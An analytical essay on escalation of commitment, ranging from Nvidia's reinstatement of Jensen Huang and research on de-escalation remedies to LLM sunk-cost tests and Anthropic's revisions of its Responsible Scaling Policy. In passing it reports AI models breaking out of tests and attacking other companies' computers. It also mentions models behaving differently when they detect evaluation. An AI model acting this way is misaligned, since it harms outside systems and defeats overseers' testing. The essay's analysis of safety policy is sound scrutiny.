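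If Nvidia's directors did not know of these earlier signs, they had no warning to disregard. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, suggested that they might never have asked Huang about them, which could expose the directors to lawsuits for failing to oversee the company. George (2026), in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets*, also called the board negligent. Such negligence differs from escalation, because directors who admire a chief executive too much to ask questions never hear the bad news.

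The statement of 8 November came closer to escalation. Nvidia's directors announced an investigation into whether anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, but also wrote that they had no reason to believe anyone had, and that they had confidence in Huang. The independent directors did not announce that they had hired an outside lawyer, Joon Kim, to conduct the investigation until two days later. The board could have opened the investigation without endorsing the person being investigated.

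The directors did not stand by that public endorsement for long. On 11 November, The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an executive who reported to him, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove him. The board met late into the night, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). By morning he had resigned. No dismissal vote became public, so it is safer to say that the directors stopped protecting him than that they fired him.

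Huang had far less power to resist than many founders. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Chip-Riese aus dem Silicon Valley* noted that he owned only 3.6% of Nvidia and had no veto. The new allegation was also easier to judge than the first, because a company can establish whether its chief executive had a relationship with a subordinate, while outsiders may never learn whether Alice Huang was a spy. This fits the evidence that people revise a position more readily when the bad news can be checked.

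In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) gave another explanation for the resignation. They believed that it was directly tied to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and that American intelligence agencies were pushing him out. According to their data, the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That figure supports their claim about smuggling, but it doesn't show who put pressure on the board.

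The directors never publicly withdrew their statement of confidence. They gave no reason for Huang's departure in their filing, and they thanked him in the announcement for his "immeasurable contributions". Trump had likewise reversed his position on AI risk without withdrawing his earlier one. It was easier for the directors to bring Huang back because they had never declared that he had done anything disqualifying.

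A campaign for his return began immediately, and by 17 November more than 180,000 people had signed an open letter, including Elon Musk and thousands who identified themselves as Nvidia employees. The investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker only urged the board not to rule out his return, a request the board could meet while waiting for the investigation. Bessent wanted a leader from outside the company. Reuters and CNBC reported on 16 November that the board was not considering reinstatement, but a week later it voted unanimously to reinstate him, with what Nvidia called "input" from senior American officials.

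Huang's value to the company could explain the vote without any bias. Wall Street analysts thought losing his vision and industry relationships would hurt Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals*. The shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value between 29 October and mid-November, though part of that fall reflected the scandal itself. The company also had no succession plan, as the analyst Gil Luria told Reuters. In the decision formula, the lack of a successor lowered the value of stopping, so keeping Huang needed a lower chance of success to be the better choice.

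But the directors were partly responsible for the lack of a succession plan. In January Huang had said "There will never be one like me", according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). Directors who believe that about a chief executive have little reason to train a replacement, and without one the company would struggle if he left. Their early faith in him can therefore make it rational to support him later, even if that faith was excessive.

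Some directors also had a lot of their own money at stake. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993 whom the board made chair when Huang resigned, held shares worth about $1.5 billion in June. A 25% fall would reduce their value by $375 million. This gave him a financial reason to want Huang back, separate from any wish to defend an old opinion. Other shareholders had the same interest in a recovery, so his holding didn't put him in conflict with them.

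Self-justification doesn't explain the whole sequence well, because a board that mainly wanted to look consistent would hardly have changed course twice in 15 days. It could still have affected the final vote if directors who had admired Huang for decades judged the evidence too leniently. Kim's findings would help show whether that happened. If he cleared Huang of the serious charges before 23 November, the board had good reason to reverse itself. If the facts had not changed since the 12th, the board must have changed its standards or its estimate of Huang's value. As of 13 November, Nvidia had not said whether the inquiry would continue or whether it would publish the results.

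The speed of the resignation doesn't prove good judgement either, because the investigation was only days old on 12 November. The directors were right the first time if the allegations were strong, but if the allegations were weak, they let an excellent chief executive go too soon and then corrected the mistake.

### Two researchers who changed their minds and one who did not

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. All three had spent decades on the technology and built their reputations on it. They saw much the same evidence after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but only Hinton and Bengio became prominent voices warning of catastrophe.

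Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer believed it. He said part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with what he called an excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he had not. AI founders use the same argument to justify what they have yet to build.

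In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. That August he described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but had given them little weight. He wrote that accepting them was hard because it meant questioning his own role, the value of his work and his self-worth.

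Bengio's difficulty is very close to what Staw meant by self-justification. But Bengio was explaining his thinking in hindsight, and people often misjudge why they held an opinion. He might have dismissed the arguments earlier because the systems of the time were weak, in which case he had judged reasonably and then responded to new evidence.

Hinton and Bengio also had less to lose by changing sides than a founder would. Hinton was 75 and could retire. Bengio worked at a university and had no company to close. Both kept their scientific standing and gained a much larger audience. They still had to admit that work they were proud of might do terrible harm. Trump and Nvidia's board made no comparable admission about their earlier positions.

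LeCun has consistently rejected their conclusion. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start his own company. He argues that language models understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well, and that more capable systems will need a different design, one that lets engineers build in safe goals. In 2024 he said researchers should have some idea of how to build a system smarter than a house cat before they worried urgently about controlling superhuman ones.

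His work for Meta gave him a reason to play down the danger. But he also told people that language models were a dead end while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he was not merely repeating what suited his employer. His steady disagreement isn't escalation, because he held his theory before the events of 2026 and others can test its consequences.

Models have now broken out of tests and attacked other companies' computers, so they can do harm however little they understand about the physical world. This weakens the suggestion that worry was premature, but it doesn't refute LeCun's claim that a different design would be easier to control. He would be escalating if he had said that language models could never do something, seen one do it, and then decided that it had never mattered.

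Three people are too few to establish what makes researchers change their minds, but their example shows that helping to create a technology doesn't determine how someone will respond to warnings about it.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Some funders who worry about AI have also helped pay for its development. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, not much less than the $38 million that Musk gave. It expected to achieve more through influence than through the money, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI.

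Critics objected to the grant straight away. The writer Ben Hoffman argued in April 2017 that OpenAI made humanity less safe, so today's criticism isn't based only on hindsight. Whether the grant was a mistake depends on what would have happened without it. OpenAI had other donors and might have developed in much the same way, but with nobody on its board appointed mainly out of concern about safety.

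The grant's influence at OpenAI lasted for a while. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned. The grant helped to put a watchful director on the board, but she didn't have enough influence to remove Altman for good. Neither fact shows whether the decision to make the grant was sound given what people knew in 2017.

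Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a second grant of this kind to OpenAI, so it doesn't seem to have escalated by giving more money to rescue its first choice. But a person can abandon one company and remain committed to the strategy behind it. Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei, went to work in 2025 for Anthropic, another developer that hopes to make AI safer by building it. He may have concluded that the strategy was right but that OpenAI was the wrong company to carry it out. To judge whether this is escalation, one would want to know what he would accept as evidence that the strategy had failed.

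### Escalation among people who warn of danger

The tests applied to AI's supporters should apply equally to its critics, because people who warn about AI can also become committed to their position. Someone who has predicted catastrophe on television, raised money to prevent it or built a career on the subject would find it embarrassing to announce that the danger had passed.

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster in the next four years, equally likely in each year. Two years pass without a disaster and she learns nothing else. Her probability for the remaining two years should fall to a third, because 25 of the original 100 percentage points have been ruled out and 25 of the remaining 75 fall in that period. If she instead gives a 50% chance for another four years, she has changed her prediction and should be able to give a reason, such as unexpectedly fast progress,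 other than that her old deadline is approaching.

Forecasters who publish their models make this easier to check. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

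The revision was awkward for a group that had put a year in the title of its forecast, and it made the group's message less dramatic. This is some evidence against escalation, but it is limited because a group can give up a date while keeping the conclusion that people care about most. Dorothy Martin's followers also accepted that the flood had not come on the day she named. Unlike them, the forecasters had written down their assumptions, so other people could see which one had failed and work out what should follow.

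A run of revisions in one direction is harder to interpret. The forecaster may be giving up an old view too slowly, as the stock analysts with unusual forecasts did. But a good forecaster should also lower the estimated risk a little after each quiet year, and raise it sharply if something alarming happens. The size of each change and the reason for it are therefore more informative than its direction.

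Continuing to warn about a danger that will probably never happen is not escalation either. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% expects it not to happen, but may still be right to demand expensive precautions. She would be escalating if her stake in the subject led her to say 5% when the evidence supported only 0.1%.

Warnings can also serve commercial interests. Singh told Peck that attention to AI's dangers was "what you want" while preparing to sell shares to the public. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called the American debate about safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Mensch competes with those companies, so he profits if customers distrust them. He also wants developers to contain and monitor their AI agents, which suggests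 he disputes his rivals' motives and priorities more than the danger itself.

Maya faced the question of what evidence would change her mind about her founder, and it is a fair question for people who warn about AI too. Some of them count a model's bad behaviour in a test as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it detected the test. The second inference is sometimes correct, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But a researcher who always reasons this way can learn nothing from the test, and should say before running it what result would make her less worried.

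## Which interventions help people reverse a decision?

Researchers have tested few ways to help people de-escalate, which means reducing or ending a commitment in response to evidence that it is failing. One is to have people say beforehand what result would change their minds. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared this method with five others in *Deescalation Strategies*. Participants chose an investment, learned that it was doing badly, and then decided how much more money to give it.

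| Remedy | What participants did or heard | Did they invest less after the bad news? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Wrote down the results below which they would change the policy | Yes |
| Less threatening failure | Heard something that eased their worry about justifying the first decision | Yes |
| Process accountability | Heard that others would judge how they made the decision | Yes |
| Thorough weighing | Listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
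| Decisions as a test of ability | Heard that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No |
| Outcome accountability | Heard that others would judge how well the first investment turned out | No, they tended to invest more |

Listing advantages and disadvantages didn't help, though it sounds like the most sensible of the six interventions. According to Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Simonson and Staw thought people might need someone to point them to the right parts of a decision. If Maya wants to keep funding her robot company, she can easily fill a page with its advantages.

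The difference between the two kinds of accountability became the best-known result, but it has not replicated. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found no effect in a second experiment with more people and a stronger form of accountability.

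Process accountability may need longer than a laboratory session to work. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that it works by making people search for information more evenly, which takes time to affect their decisions. That could explain why the effect is missing, but researchers still have to show that the effect exists. FORRT lists no attempts to replicate the results for minimum targets or for a less threatening failure, so these results have not failed to replicate, but they still come from a single study.

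### Stopping rules and budgets

Maya could write her own rule for when to stop, or her partners could write it for her. This choice seems to matter. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives the job of deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tried five remedies:

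- drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes;
- drawing attention to what else the money could do;
- a stopping rule that the executive wrote at the launch;
- a stopping rule that the executive received ready-made and accepted at the launch;
- a new person to make the decision to stop or continue.

The new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by the ready-made rule. Neither better information nor the rules executives wrote for themselves helped much. None of the five interventions removed the bias completely.

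Self-written rules did poorly, which conflicts with Simonson and Staw's result, since their participants set their own minimum targets. Perhaps people write lenient rules when they expect to be tempted later. Maya might promise to stop only if all three trial customers cancel, when losing two should be enough. Or she might write a good rule and then decide that a customer who has only "paused" the trial doesn't count. A rule written by her partners could still be vague, but she wouldn't have chosen the wording. In the experiment on marketing a software product, people who had a standard for judging their results escalated less, which also gives rules some support.

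Armstrong and colleagues found little escalation in their marketing experiments, so it isn't clear how much bias a rule usually has to correct. A rule can also cause mistakes. Pala and colleagues object that a fixed stopping point discourages people from finding out why a project is failing. If two of Maya's customers cancel because a strike has closed their warehouses, the rule requires her to end a project that may have nothing wrong with it.

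Budgets have the same advantage and the same defect. Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set a limit on their total spending and stop when they reach it, and that they escalate mainly when they have set no budget or when their spending is hard to track. But a budget includes money already spent, so keeping to it can make people stop too soon. Suppose Maya budgeted $20 million for the robot and has spent all of it. Another $2 million would give her an even chance of a $10 million sale, which is worth $5 million on average. She should spend the extra money, but keeping to her budget would prevent it.

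Stopping a project too soon may also affect decisions about the next one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly persisting with a project and wrongly abandoning one had different effects on how much the managers escalated later. A firm that wants its managers to stop more often should therefore keep a record of the good projects it gave up, so that it can learn from both kinds of mistake.

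### Replacing the person who decided

Bringing in a new decision-maker has better field evidence than any other remedy. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Bad loans did not consistently predict managers' departures, so it is less likely that the banks were just dismissing people for lending badly. But some new managers may have written off loans worth keeping because they could still blame a predecessor.

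Jin and Scherbina (2011) studied managers who took over existing investment funds. The new managers were more likely to sell inherited shares that had been losing value than other inherited shares. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how continuing managers traded the same shares. This comparison is useful because both groups could see the same prices and news. However, new managers may also sell because they want a clean start.

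Guenzel's study of takeovers found that a change of leader doesn't fully undo the commitment. The laboratory evidence is less clear than the field evidence. FORRT records a mixed outcome for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of whether passing responsibility to someone else reduces escalation.

Handing a decision to someone new may do little to reverse it if that person already favors the original choice, as experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues on earlier preferences suggest. If Maya hands her investment to Tom because he loves the robot, he will probably stick with it. A board that lets a departing chief executive choose his successor runs the same risk.

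Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested replacement on 123 employees of an international engineering firm who had management experience. They gave the employees a story, based on the firm's own business, in which somebody had authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The firm had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Employees could keep the remaining $40,000 or risk it for a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000. The gamble cost $40,000 and returned $20,000 on average, so they should have refused it.

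Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgement, and others read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many took the gamble.

| Who authorised the spending | "Good judgement" | "Poor judgement" |
|---|---|---|
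| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the people who had authorised the spending gambled, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it, so replacing the manager would have made almost no difference on average. Replacement would have reduced gambling if the firm had praised the original manager's judgement, and increased it if the firm had criticised that judgement.

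### Why reassurance can make things worse

The employees who escalated most had just been told that their judgement was sound. Two years earlier, Staw and Jerry Ross had recommended that kind of reassurance to managers, on the theory that people who don't fear for their careers find it easier to stop. The reassurance made continuing look less risky to the employees responsible for the decision, but they continued rather than stopped. On average, those who had heard praise wanted at least a 29% chance of success before they paid, while those who had heard criticism wanted at least 49%.

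Wording, rather than praise, could explain this. The reassured employees read that they could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while the criticised ones read that they would "accept a loss" of $60,000. The wording and the feedback always changed together, so we can't separate their effects. However, prospect theory predicts that talk of losses makes people gamble more, and the criticised employees gambled less. The wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

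Dunegan and colleagues concluded that firms should keep the original manager and describe disappointing results in negative terms. One experiment involving an imaginary sale is weak support for that conclusion. Real managers can avoid criticism by keeping bad results to themselves, which the employees in the experiment couldn't do.

*The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) suggests that reassurance helps when it concerns something other than the failed decision, which would reconcile this result with Simonson and Staw's. In one experiment, 56 students did a version of Staw's task. Some of those who had chosen a failing division then answered questions about the value that mattered most to them, such as religion or politics, and gave the division $8.6 million of the next $20 million. Others answered questions about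 the value that mattered least to them and gave it $12.6 million. Students who had inherited the choice gave $10.2 million.

In another of their experiments, 84 students hired a trader who then performed badly. Some had first taken a supposed personality test and heard that they were either unusually creative or unusually good at making decisions. The rest received no feedback about themselves. Compared with no praise, praise for creativity reduced students' commitment to the trader by about 0.4 standard deviations, while praise for decision-making raised it by about the same amount. So Maya's partners should not console her by calling her a brilliant judge of founders. They might do better to ask her advice about something she does well before discussing the robots again.

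These results are attractive, but the experiment on values had only 18 to 20 people in each condition, and the difference between students who chose the division and students who inherited it was not statistically significant. In the hiring experiment, a separate group of students had rated creativity as only slightly less relevant to the task than decision-making skill. The theory also comes from research on cognitive dissonance, parts of which have failed to replicate. Sivanathan and colleagues never measured whether people felt threatened, so even if the effect is real, the explanation may be wrong.

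### Remedies that encourage people to hide the problem

When a loan officer reports that a loan has become riskier, the bank can monitor the officer more closely or give the borrower to a different officer. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending and found that both measures reduced escalation. It also found that some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's rating when doing so would mean closer monitoring or losing the account.

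Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 loans go bad and each would normally cost the bank $1 million. Early intervention reduces the cost of a loan to $0.7 million, but a loan that an officer conceals ends up costing $1.5 million. If officers conceal 20 of the loans, the bank loses $86 million instead of the $100 million it would have lost without the policy. If they conceal 40, it loses $102 million, so the policy leaves the bank worse off even though early intervention still reduces the cost of every loan it reaches.

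| Loans concealed | Loss on reported loans | Loss on concealed loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 million | $0 | $70 million |
| 20 | $56 million | $30 million | $86 million |
| 40 | $42 million | $60 million | $102 million |

A bank looking only at the reported loans would see a 30% saving in every row, so the backfire is hard to detect. It may have happened where managers believe their monitoring works well.

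The obvious fix is to have something the decision-maker doesn't control trigger the review. The bank could move every borrower to a new officer after three years, or review loans at random. Either method would catch some of the bad loans that officers conceal, and officers would no longer face an extra penalty for reporting honestly. One drawback of rotation is that the new officer has to learn the borrower's business. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* similarly says that outside oversight and divided responsibility in general take substantial resources and have other bad effects.

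The same incentive could arise at an AI company that delays a model whenever its own staff judge a test result dangerous. The people who want to release the model then have a reason to find the result ambiguous.

### Changing how people see the project

Some remedies leave the decision-maker in place and try to change what she notices. Pala and colleagues asked students to imagine being directors of a supermarket chain who had strongly supported a plan to cut prices. After learning that the plan was doing badly, some students received a list of important factors to watch, and others received a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how factors affect each other. The diagram might show, for example, that lower prices attract customers but also provoke rivals to cut theirs.

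Students could invest up to €1 million. After the bad news, those with no aid invested €624,000, those with the list €489,000, and those with the diagram €433,000. The diagram group clearly differed from the group with no aid, while the list group differed only weakly, and the diagram was not reliably better than the list. Most of the diagram's benefit may therefore come from simply reminding people what matters.

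All three groups had started at around €750,000 to €775,000, so even students without an aid cut their investment when the news was bad. Students given the diagram cut more, but the experiment provides little evidence about people who respond to bad news by spending more. The results also cover only 116 of the 168 students. Boulding and colleagues found that better information did little to help executives, which makes optimism about lists harder to justify.

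People running real projects rarely face a simple choice between continuing to pay and stopping. Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport, which worked so badly that it delayed the airport's opening. They divided the city's reversal into four stages: recognising the problem, re-examining the plan, searching for an alternative, and carrying out the exit. Denver built a conventional system as a backup.

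Redefining the problem matters because it changes which options count as success. City officials trying to finish an automated baggage system will keep repairing it, but if they redefine the goal as opening the airport, they can also consider luggage carts. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article by the same two researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, counts both redirecting and abandoning a project as de-escalation. Maya could redirect her project by selling her company's navigation software to another robot maker.

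The Denver airport case can show how a retreat happened, but a single case can't establish that redefining the problem caused it. Denver was also losing money every month the airport stayed closed, which might have forced a change regardless of how anyone described the problem. Redefining a problem can even support escalation, as when a founder justifies asking for more money by saying that his failed robot was "really a data project."

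### Could an AI adviser serve as an uncommitted reviewer?

An AI model might seem an ideal outsider because it has no career to protect and didn't choose the investment. It would also be much cheaper than a new manager. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether a language model escalates its commitment when it makes investment decisions itself. They ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025.

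In 2,000 of the trials, the model did Staw's original task. After bad results, it gave the division an average of $4.7 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.2 million if a predecessor had. Staw's students had given $13 million and $9 million in the same two conditions. After good results, the model gave about $14 million whoever had made the first choice. Funding a division according to its past performance isn't always good judgement, but the model showed no sign of giving extra money to support its own earlier choice.

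In the next 2,000 trials, which most resembled a reviewer's job, a vice-president who had made the first investment asked the model for advice on a new plan. The model supported him in none of 500 trials when he wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly, and in only 28 of 500 when the division had done well. An adviser that rejects nearly every plan will catch nearly every case of escalation, but Maya would learn almost nothing about her robots from its refusal.

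Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss a failing investment. They report that the pair escalated in 99.2% of trials when the two were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. If true, this would be a strong warning against letting several AI agents reach a consensus, but the figures are inconsistent. The paper also gives these two percentages as the average share of money that went to the consumer division. The average over both groups should then be about 73%, but the paper reports 49%. The result is too uncertain to use until someone resolves this discrepancy.

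In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on it, his job was insecure, he was getting divorced and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave this failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The researchers compared that with an even split but didn't repeat the test without the personal details, so we don't know how much difference those details made. The model may also have been playing the role accurately, since an executive whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it.

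*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. The test used Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-proof plane and a rewritten version, with and without earlier spending, and also reversed the order of the possible answers. All 2,000 responses were against investing.

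Its probabilities still moved. The table shows the average probability that Jev gave to investing.

| Version of the story | Nothing spent yet | Money already spent, "No" listed first | Money already spent, "Yes" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Rewritten | 0.0% | 9.2% | 9.4% |

Whether this change matters depends on how people use Jev's answer. A firm that reads only Jev's choice would never see the change. But if another firm sent every project with at least a 5% probability to a partners' meeting, past spending alone would be enough to make the partners reconsider the plane. Part of the change may be reasonable, because the plane in the original story is nearly finished.

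In the same test, Jev solved a well-known probability problem correctly in all 500 responses but got a rewritten version wrong in all 500. When choosing between two safety programmes, it picked the one that reduced more harm in 99.6% of responses with the answers in one order and 65.6% with the order reversed. Imperatrice and colleagues also cite two studies of sunk costs in other language models. One found little effect, and the other found effects that varied between models. A good score on a famous test of bias is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a real decision, which won't look like the test.

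The person asking is another source of bias. If Maya writes the question, she chooses which facts the model gets, and she can ask again until she likes the answer. Her partners could write it instead. They could leave out who made the first investment, ask with and without the past spending, and ask again with the options in reverse order. If the advice changes, they should distrust it. Anyone deciding whether to keep backing an AI company should also avoid relying only on a model that company trained.

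None of these experiments tested whether advice from an AI makes a committed person stop. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because people can easily ignore even an impartial reviewer. The AI's role also resembles that of a devil's advocate, someone who deliberately argues against a plan. Pala and colleagues report that an experiment on devil's advocates gave only marginal support to the idea that they reduce escalation.

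### The remedies ranked by evidence

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each remedy reduces escalation, not how large the effect might be. The order near the bottom is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new decision-maker | Banks, investment funds and senior executives | Mixed laboratory results, and little help if the newcomer favours the project |
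| 2 | A stopping rule written by someone else | Senior executives | May stop a good project |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Commercial lenders | People may hide bad news |
| 4 | Self-set targets and budgets | Simonson and Staw, and Heath | Self-written rules did little for Boulding and colleagues' executives |
| 5 | A list or diagram of important factors | One student experiment | Better information did little for the same executives |
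| 6 | Praise for unrelated strengths | Three small student experiments | Praise for decision-making had the opposite effect |
| 7 | Redefining the problem | The Denver airport case | No comparison with a similar project |
| 8 | Process accountability | Simonson and Staw | Two later experiments found no effect |
| 9 | An AI reviewer | Models sometimes avoid escalation themselves | No test of whether people follow the advice |

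The top two remedies require someone with the power to impose them. Maya's partners can put Tom in charge of her investment or set a stopping rule for her, but a founder who controls the votes would have to agree to either one.

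## Do thresholds set in advance make AI companies stop?

Even a founder who controls the votes can agree to a stopping rule before he knows whether he will want to break it. Several AI companies have published safety policies based on this idea. The policies set advance thresholds, which are conditions that should trigger a stop, a delay or a stronger safeguard.

Suppose Maya's robot company adopts such a policy. It specifies a danger (a robot that keeps moving after someone presses the stop button), a test (10,000 presses) and a threshold (more than one failure). If a new robot crosses the threshold, the company won't ship it until engineers have fixed the fault. An AI company sets similar thresholds for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. When a model crosses one, the company normally adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against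 theft, and halts only if those safeguards aren't ready.

Such thresholds resemble the minimum targets that led Simonson and Staw's participants to invest less after bad news. But in Boulding and colleagues' experiment, stopping rules that executives wrote for themselves did little. AI companies usually write their own thresholds too, and they also run the tests, decide whether the results cross the threshold, and can change it. If Maya's founder can raise the limit to five failures on the day the test finds three, the policy won't stop him from continuing if he wants to.

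### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the lower levels in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

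The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet level 3, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) explained that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. Someone escalating a commitment would have used that doubt as a reason to carry on. But Anthropic also described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, so the episode doesn't show that a threshold could make the company give up a model.

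Anthropic kept to most of the details, with some lapses. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal danger, which seems fair. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

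### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safeguards in the industry list and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It put its own plans in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals. In exchange, it promised detailed reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

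Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done little. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own top standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

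Anthropic could have kept its old promise and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and it was right to retreat openly instead. But two of its three reasons for withdrawing the promise were foreseeable. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would be hard to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then, but a promise to stop matters most when nobody else has stepped in. Anthropic also withdrew the promise because of a forecast, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

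After Anthropic weakened its commitment, the rating group SaferAI cut the policy's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and placed it in a "weak" category, according to the online summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. In the first of the new reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

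Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
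| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it can |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the others, and AI founders usually describe it when they explain why they can't stop. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it hasn't promised to.

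### Learning or moving the line?

A company should sometimes change its thresholds, just as Maya's engineers should repair a broken sensor and run the test again. A justified change is easier to tell from an excuse if we know whether the company announced it before seeing the result, whether the new rule is stricter or looser, and whether people with no stake in the product accept the reason.

Several of Anthropic's amendments had plausible reasons but awkward timing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so it no longer had to write the rules for a level before building models at that level. On 14 May 2025, the same month it put level 3 into effect, it stopped requiring level 3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from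 large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. Both points may well be true, but Anthropic could have made them a year earlier.

The threshold for AI research changed the most. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, progress had to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. If extra staff and chips had, hypothetically, already raised the pace to 1.4 times its 2018 to 2024 level, the February threshold would be 2 times the 2018 to 2024 pace and the July threshold would be 2.8 times.

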